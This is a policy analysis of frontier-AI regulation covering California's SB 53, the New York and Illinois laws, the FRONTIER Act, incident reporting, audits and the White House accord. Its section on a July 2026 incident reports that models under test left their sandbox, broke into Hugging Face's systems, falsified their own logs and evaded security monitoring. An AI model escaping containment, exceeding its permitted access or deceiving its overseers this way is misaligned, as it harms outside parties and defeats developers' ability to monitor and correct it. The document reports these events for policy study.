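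Anthropic rewrote its framework the same month and dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that pausing while competitors continued would not make the world safer. SB 53 permits such changes as long as the company publishes them with a justification, so the law gave California no power to prevent this one.

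The companies' thresholds specify which kinds of ability matter but leave a lot to judgement. Under OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability, for instance, the company decides which targets count as well defended and how many successes are enough. But the framework led OpenAI to disclose that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They also think the state needs to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, its supporters were still debating how much a company has to put in its framework.

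### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that disclosure becomes a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

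Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's transparency as only "partial". According to the analysis, the law produces a lot of disclosure but does nothing to ensure that anyone understands or uses the information, and California has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI.

Defenders reply that the law is deliberately modest. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that timely disclosure gives the state the data it needs while leaving companies room to experiment. This argument has some merit, since a rule written in early 2025 about how to test for hacking ability would be badly out of date by now. But the data will not help the state much unless someone there can interpret it. The Office of Emergency Services, which plans for earthquakes and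 wildfires, will need AI specialists to interpret a quarterly summary about a model evading its monitors. New York's plan to fund an office with fees from developers is a more convincing answer to this problem.

When a company can be penalized for breaking its own safety framework, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework as vague as possible. A company that sets a numerical threshold takes on legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. This problem is more serious than box-ticking because the law itself creates the incentive.

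Developers still have some reason to publish detailed frameworks, because customers, journalists and prospective employees can compare them, and a conspicuously empty one may embarrass the company. New York's requirement for detail should also help, if the new office uses its rule-making power. The surest remedy is a minimum standard like Europe's, but officials would have to decide what counts as safe enough, and they may not know.

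Detailed disclosures could reveal a company's model-building methods to competitors and its weak safeguards to attackers. To reduce these risks, all three state laws allow redactions and keep the internal-use summaries out of public records.

Those protections give companies a lot of discretion. No official in California routinely compares the redacted text with the original, so a developer could hide an embarrassing result as a trade secret and probably get away with it. The attorney general could seek the original in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue. Illinois will let auditors see the unredacted versions. The European approach, which gives regulators everything and the public a summary, is better still on this point, but it requires a government that can keep the documents safe.

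SB 53 can miss small developers of dangerous models. A company with $499 million in revenue can train a model as powerful as OpenAI's without having to publish a safety framework. A developer that uses fewer than 10^26 operations to train its models has no duties under the law, even if a model is very good at biology or hacking.

The bill's sponsors narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, and the legislature must pass any it wants to adopt.

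The revenue threshold probably misses few companies now, since training a frontier model is so expensive, but it could miss a start-up that has raised billions and has little revenue. The compute threshold will become the bigger problem if developers can get dangerous abilities from smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

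### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. The AI industry has sought this for years. Its broadest attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, makes the same argument.

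In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, and EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The threat of litigation may have influenced Colorado's decision, but the legal question remained unsettled and SB 53 stayed in force.

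The most serious proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its safety provisions came from their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Like the state laws, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would require more of larger developers. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's requirements include published information about models, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

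The bill would also clearly define the power that the Commerce Department improvised against Anthropic in June. A cabinet secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. If Congress passed that clause, Commerce could probably no longer use export controls to do so, unless it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

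Most of the dispute concerns the bill's effect on state law. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" left some doubt about whether this applied to existing laws, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized". States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI and kept their protections for children.

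A federal law of this kind sets a ceiling because states may not demand more. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a floor instead, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This is a large concession to the states, though the summary does not specify who would judge which law is more protective. For example, it is hard to say whether a state law that requires more detailed frameworks but has a higher revenue threshold is stronger or weaker overall.

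The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

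At a debate in Washington on December 1, the group's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint is fair for AI law in general, where states define products differently and impose conflicting rules on checking users' ages. It is much weaker for frontier disclosure, since the three state laws are nearly identical and exempt small businesses from almost all of their requirements.

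OpenAI has also wanted federal rules to take priority. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily partnered with a federal testing centre should get relief from state laws. That August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California adopted only a small part of this idea, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. OpenAI's proposal would have cut duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a voluntary and possibly confidential agreement replace a public legal duty.

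Supporters of state laws worry about losing the only binding rules the country has. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that combining basic federal disclosure rules with a ban on stricter state rules could legitimise inaction. At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce a bill on published safety plans that he withdrew earlier in 2026. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

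Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the end of November, the revised text was still unpublished, and the original bill was formally before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill lapses with this Congress in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's will have taken effect by then.

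## Reporting AI incidents to governments

In an incident report, a developer tells a government that something has gone wrong with one of its models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts any event that caused real harm, or could have, as an incident. An event that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss.

Sending the report is one step in a longer process. Someone has to detect the event, decide whether it must be reported, and notify the right office while officials can still act. The developer has to preserve its records so that investigators can establish the cause. It then has to fix the problem, and other developers need to hear about it because they often test similar models in similar ways. The laws deal mostly with notification, but the incident that first tested them, in July 2026, exposed more problems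 with the other steps.

### Triggers and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define in nearly identical words. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", and its Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
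|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
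| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | Anonymised summary from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2029 | No routine publication |

When there is imminent danger, an American developer must tell the appropriate police or public safety agency. In Europe, a signatory of the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

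The state deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, as Pozza and colleagues explain, and Illinois has the same test. If a company's lawyers spent a month deciding whether an event qualified, the company could argue in California that it had discovered nothing reportable until they finished. That argument would be much harder to make in New York or Illinois.

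The first report can be very short. California's SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may send more later but doesn't have to. New York's office can write rules requiring further information after an incident, but California's cannot.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but journalists cannot obtain the reports under public records law.

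The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older laws that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if there is no data breach and no effect on investors. One bill in Congress would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, before any harm occurs.

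### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Avcioglu (2026) gives the main dates from OpenAI's report, and other accounts describe the earlier warnings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
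| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices models under test reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 11–13 | The models intrude into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach by an AI agent |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
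| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, alongside a 91-page outside analysis |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face and the public quickly once it knew about the break-in, but it was much slower to detect it. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything. Metz and Stone of Bloomberg report that OpenAI responded after an alert about models tampering with its own research systems, which the company said was unrelated to the break-in. Without that separate misbehaviour, OpenAI might have taken even longer.

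Classification also failed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to the test and left the test running. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had the benefit of hindsight, but an internal team had already seen related behaviour a month before the alert.

OpenAI says the incident affected no customer data or products. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

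### Was it a critical safety incident?

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been injured in July, and the models broke into another company's systems; nobody stole OpenAI's weights.
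2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The July losses were nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the law does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but again without injuring anyone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

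Only the fourth could apply, and it has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was uncertain whether each condition was met. On deception, they pointed out that the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task, without hiding anything. The August reports strengthened the case that the models deceived OpenAI. The models had falsified parts of their own activity logs and tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies.

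The second condition is probably met. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking ability, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception for evaluations does not fit well.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, and the most likely basis for Snow's answer. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. But the July incident could also be read as meeting the condition, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the incident involved both. The dispute is over whether it showed that a similar incident causing a billion dollars in damage had become materially more likely.

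The state's conclusion is defensible, but the definition serves its purpose poorly. A developer has to settle three contested questions before it knows whether to send a short report to an emergency office. Arnold and Llerena object that answering them often requires the information the report is supposed to produce.

California chose this narrow scope by amending its bill to limit some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also started with a broader definition. Its original act would have covered an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That definition might well have covered July's events, but New York replaced it with California's before the law took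 effect.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the law fairly, but this incident involved a model acting against its developer's restrictions, which is one of the dangers listed in the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger version of the law.

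### What Europe was told, and what other companies found

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. The notice's contents are not public. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, although the Commission's power to fine developers for ignoring it began only on August 2. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and OpenAI learned of it on July 19, the first report was due by July 24.

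Europe therefore received a notice that California's law apparently did not require. But Kara points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic and Meta soon made similar disclosures, saying their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three companies, Merken and Scarcella report. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

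Other developers found some of these incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look for similar ones. This suggests that the number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard companies search. A government cannot tell from report counts alone whether a developer that reports nothing has safe models or poor monitoring.

### Kara's seven changes

Kara's most valuable proposal is to make developers report near misses. OpenAI's team noticed by about May 26 that models had reached the internet without permission. If California had required developers to report this within 15 days, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. A report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, when the intrusion was already under way. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been due on June 30.

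California could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, so a report might have changed nothing. Its best chance of preventing the break-in was through its effect on the company, where someone would have had to connect the June alert with the May events and explain to the state why the test was still running. Keeping the test running is harder to defend in a report to the state than when on-call staff make the decision and nobody outside the company reads their reasons.

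Kara would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover some of these, since their reporting forms include a question about internal use. California would mainly need to relax the requirements for injury and increased catastrophic risk, and to stop exempting evaluations when a model affects somebody outside the company. The change could matter more in Europe, because the AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and an unreleased model did most of the work in July. If a developer doesn't have to report what such a model does, the rules don't cover the period when its safeguards are weakest.

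**Independent investigation.** OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, to study the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the period they examined at July 7 to 13, while Mission Local says it began on June 26. In both accounts, the study excluded the May warnings and OpenAI's response after July 19. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or whether it had properly investigated and repaired the failures.

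Their analysis is still good evidence about what the models did, and it probably would not exist if OpenAI had refused access. But it cannot show whether managers ignored a warning they should have acted on. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but they were validating its account of the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and proposes a permanent agency to carry them out. Such an investigator would need the power to choose its own questions, demand documents and publish its findings without the developer's approval. CAISSI has useful expertise but is too small for this and cannot compel anyone to cooperate. New York's new office is unlikely at first to have the skills to investigate a complex break-in.

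**Safe harbours.** A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends one because developers are reluctant to hand over information that could expose them to lawsuits. They have reason to worry, since by late August California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the July incident, Alabama's had subpoenaed OpenAI, and others had asked the company to preserve documents.

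Kara suggests piloting a safe harbour, which is wise because nobody knows how much more candid it would make companies. If the protection were too generous, a careless company could escape liability by filing a report. A better pilot would stop lawyers from using the report itself as evidence, provided the company filed it on time and left nothing important out. Companies that concealed an incident would get no protection. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in using its own records, and a prosecutor could still obtain the original logs.

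Kara's two proposals on evidence respond to the problem Hugging Face faced when it could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* describes days of speculation before OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had never noticed, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible. Kara therefore calls for more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. Developers could keep records of the outside systems their agents contact and check those records when a victim comes forward. Labels attached to the agents would be less dependable, because a model that falsifies its logs might also remove a label, and a criminal running an open model certainly could.

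Kara also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers published documents but not incident logs. Since the July models altered some of their own records, developers need to keep at least one copy of the logs where the models cannot write to it. Keeping this copy would cost little compared with an investigation, and without it an independent investigator might have nothing reliable to examine.

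The last change would require developers to plan repairs. Officials would check that the repairs happen and share the lessons across the industry. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and now automatically pages researchers and security engineers when a model acts dangerously. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether these measures work.

Other developers could also learn from the causes. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their environment when the proper tools failed, according to Sabin. Any company that trains models in the same way could have the same problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)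 found it unclear how they use the agreement. The forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, accepts that the right people need timely notice. Regulators could require that notice without asking developers to publish the details.

### What aviation can teach

A crash in December 1974 showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. A TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

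The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because NASA cannot punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing the contents. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

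A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes, while the FAA writes and enforces the rules. Lawyers cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This arrangement encourages witnesses to talk without giving airlines immunity.

AI policy can borrow that division of labour. An office that collects reports of near misses should not also punish developers, and investigators should not need the developer's permission to ask questions. Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treat the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions. In a 2024 British proposal that also drew on aviation and medicine, Shaffer Shane wanted the government's technology department to build its own capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents.

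Aviation's anonymity will be much harder to copy. Tens of thousands of flights a day make it difficult to recognise a crew from a report with the names removed, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If California's summary described a model that left its test environment and broke into a company hosting datasets, readers would know which developer was involved. An honest summary may therefore have to either make the developer identifiable or be too vague for others to learn much from it.

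AI developers also differ from the pilots who report to NASA. A pilot admits a personal mistake and wants to keep a licence, so relief from a modest penalty is persuasive. An AI developer's report may reveal a decision by its executives, with billions of dollars and several lawsuits at stake, so the same relief will persuade it less. Confidential reports from individual engineers would be closer to NASA's system and would overlap with whistleblower protections.

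Aviation investigators also have better evidence than AI investigators. Crashes are obvious and flight recorders usually survive them, whereas an intrusion by an AI system can go unnoticed for weeks, and the system may have tampered with the record. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Findings about an airliner can also stay useful for longer, because it remains in service for decades and a repair can protect thousands of later flights. A developer may replace an AI model before investigators finish studying it, so lessons about how to build a secure test environment should last longer than lessons about one model.

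The FAA can ground an aircraft type or order every airline to repair it, but California's emergency office has no equivalent power over AI models. Copying aviation's incident reporting without some way to act on the reports would leave out much of what made aviation's system work.

### Too many reports, leaks, and smaller models

Rules that require developers to report near misses could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Models often try to cheat on tests or get around restrictions, and most of those attempts have no consequences. UK AISI's July mishap occurred in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 tests would have about 410 events to report. An official would learn little more from 410 forms than from one report that gave the total, described the worst case and explained the common cause.

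The rule should therefore list recognisable events instead of requiring developers to judge whether risk has "materially" increased. It could require developers to give notice within 72 hours if a model under test gained access to an outside network without permission, altered its own logs or acted against a third party. Developers could describe lesser events in a quarterly report. Arnold and Llerena favour similar flexibility, with a simple early notice and a fuller account after the developer has contained the problem. They would also let regulators adjust the categories, since an event that is alarming this year may be well understood next year.

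Such a list would still miss incidents that nobody anticipated. A general duty to report anything that reveals a serious and unexpected failure of safeguards could catch some of them, but it would bring back some of the vagueness that weakens SB 53. Officials could limit this problem by publishing examples and reserving penalties for clear cases.

Attackers could use a leaked report to exploit an unrepaired flaw, and competitors could use it to learn how a developer trains its models. The first notice need not include those details. Investigators can inspect the most sensitive records on the company's premises, and a government can wait for the repair before publishing anything that would help an attacker. These precautions take time, but keeping every report secret is also risky, because other companies may go on using the same faulty software or test procedure. The state laws strike a reasonable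 balance on confidentiality, but so few events qualify for reporting that officials have little to share.

Matias and Zhang object more broadly that reporting limited to frontier models will miss many incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had already deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. A compute threshold does not measure how much freedom such an agent has or what systems it can reach. The developer of an open model also cannot see what happens after someone installs it on a private server.

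This is a strong argument for collecting reports from hospitals, banks, software companies and others who use AI, but a weaker one for applying the frontier deadlines to all of them, because a small business may not know which model caused a problem or why. CSET proposes mandatory reports for designated organisations, a voluntary channel for incidents the mandatory rules don't cover, and an accessible way for the public to report. California already does some of this. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models, and the state's portal accepts reports from anyone, but the same narrow definition of a critical incident applies to both. Widening that definition for voluntary reports would create no new reporting duties, although the Office of Emergency Services would need staff to read the additional reports.

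## Audits and whistleblowers: checking what developers say

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. They pick the tests, summarise the results and redact what they consider secret, so readers often can't tell a careful account from a flattering one. In a November lawsuit, California alleged that OpenAI had misled the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Outsiders can check a developer's account mainly by sending in an auditor or hearing from an employee who knows what happened.

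### What an audit can ask

People use the word "audit" for checks that answer quite different questions:

- Did the company follow its own plan?
- Is the plan adequate?
- Is the model safe?

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from the discussion of SB 53, promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology until a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. An auditor reads the test logs and confirms that the filter reached 99% before release, so Halden followed its plan.

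The plan could still be a poor one. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Attackers learn from failures, so real attempts are not independent, which makes the 99% rule look weaker still. A better filter would not prove the model safe either, because the model might be good at hacking, which this rule does not cover, or Halden's testers might have missed some of its ability in biology.

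A company can more easily pass an audit of whether it followed its framework the vaguer the framework is. Auditors can check compliance using records and interviews. To judge the framework itself, they also need some view of how much risk is acceptable. To judge the model, they need access to it and tests like those UK AISI runs.

### An Illinois audit from start to finish

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which California and New York do not, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit requirement as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever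 is later.

**Hiring.** Halden chooses the auditor, which doesn't need a state licence. The Illinois statute requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have detailed standards, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

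To keep the audit independent, the law bars Halden and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Halden pays the auditor and cannot make the fee depend on the findings, but it can hire a different firm the next year. An auditor that charges $3 million a year and hopes to keep Halden for five years could lose $12 million in later fees if its first report is harsh. The law doesn't limit how long Halden can keep the same firm, and it is unclear whether a separate contract to test Halden's models would count as a financial interest.

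The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what Halden has published. To protect its secrets from theft, Halden can make the auditor read the materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions are sensible, but an auditor without notes will struggle to support a finding that Halden disputes. The law does not expressly entitle the auditor to run tests on the model.

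**Scope and report.** The auditor decides whether Halden has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. That section requires Halden to follow its own framework, so the audit covers whether it did. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether Halden reported every one. The report must describe any material deviations and assess Halden's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it.

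**Publication.** Halden must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Halden makes the redactions, and officials who ask for access are entitled only to the redacted version. But the law exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

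A critical report does not block a release, though the attorney general could use it in a case against Halden for breaking its framework. Halden must hire an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The 30 days start only when the report arrives, so the public may not see a report until well after January 2028. The auditor has no duty to say whether Halden's framework is too weak.

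### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed a short voluntary agreement with six companies on September 29, 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
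2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties. Business Standard notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee, and companies don't have to publish the findings.

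The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the companies had already promised most of what is in the four commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The newsletter focuses more on a line about regular meetings to set safety standards. Companies that agree among themselves to slow development risk breaking antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses four AI developers of doing so. The line could matter more than the audits if it protects companies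 from such claims. However, the accord is not a statute, and a court might give it little weight.

The accord had no dates until administration officials met the six companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors, who have no deadline to finish, will start work a month before the standards have to exist. The board committees will "aim" to meet by January 31 as well, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

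The administration may say more around the start of February, when the Super Intelligence Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days from its announcement to deliver the report.

### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organization is a private body that would check developers' safety practices under a government licence. The government would set the result it wants, and several organizations would compete to develop ways of checking whether developers achieve it. One attraction is that a private body can match the AI industry's pay for engineers.

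The FRONTIER Act would create such a system nationally. A Commerce Department under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Only "very large frontier developers" would have to use them. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue, ten times the Illinois figure.

| | Illinois law | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act, July version |
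|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Six signatories | "Very large" developers |
| Who checks | An independent firm without a licence | An outside auditor or evaluator | A federally licensed verifier |
| Main question | Did the company comply with the law and its own framework? | Do the company's controls work as intended? | Does the framework adequately reduce catastrophic risk? |
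| Force | State law, audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Bill in Congress |

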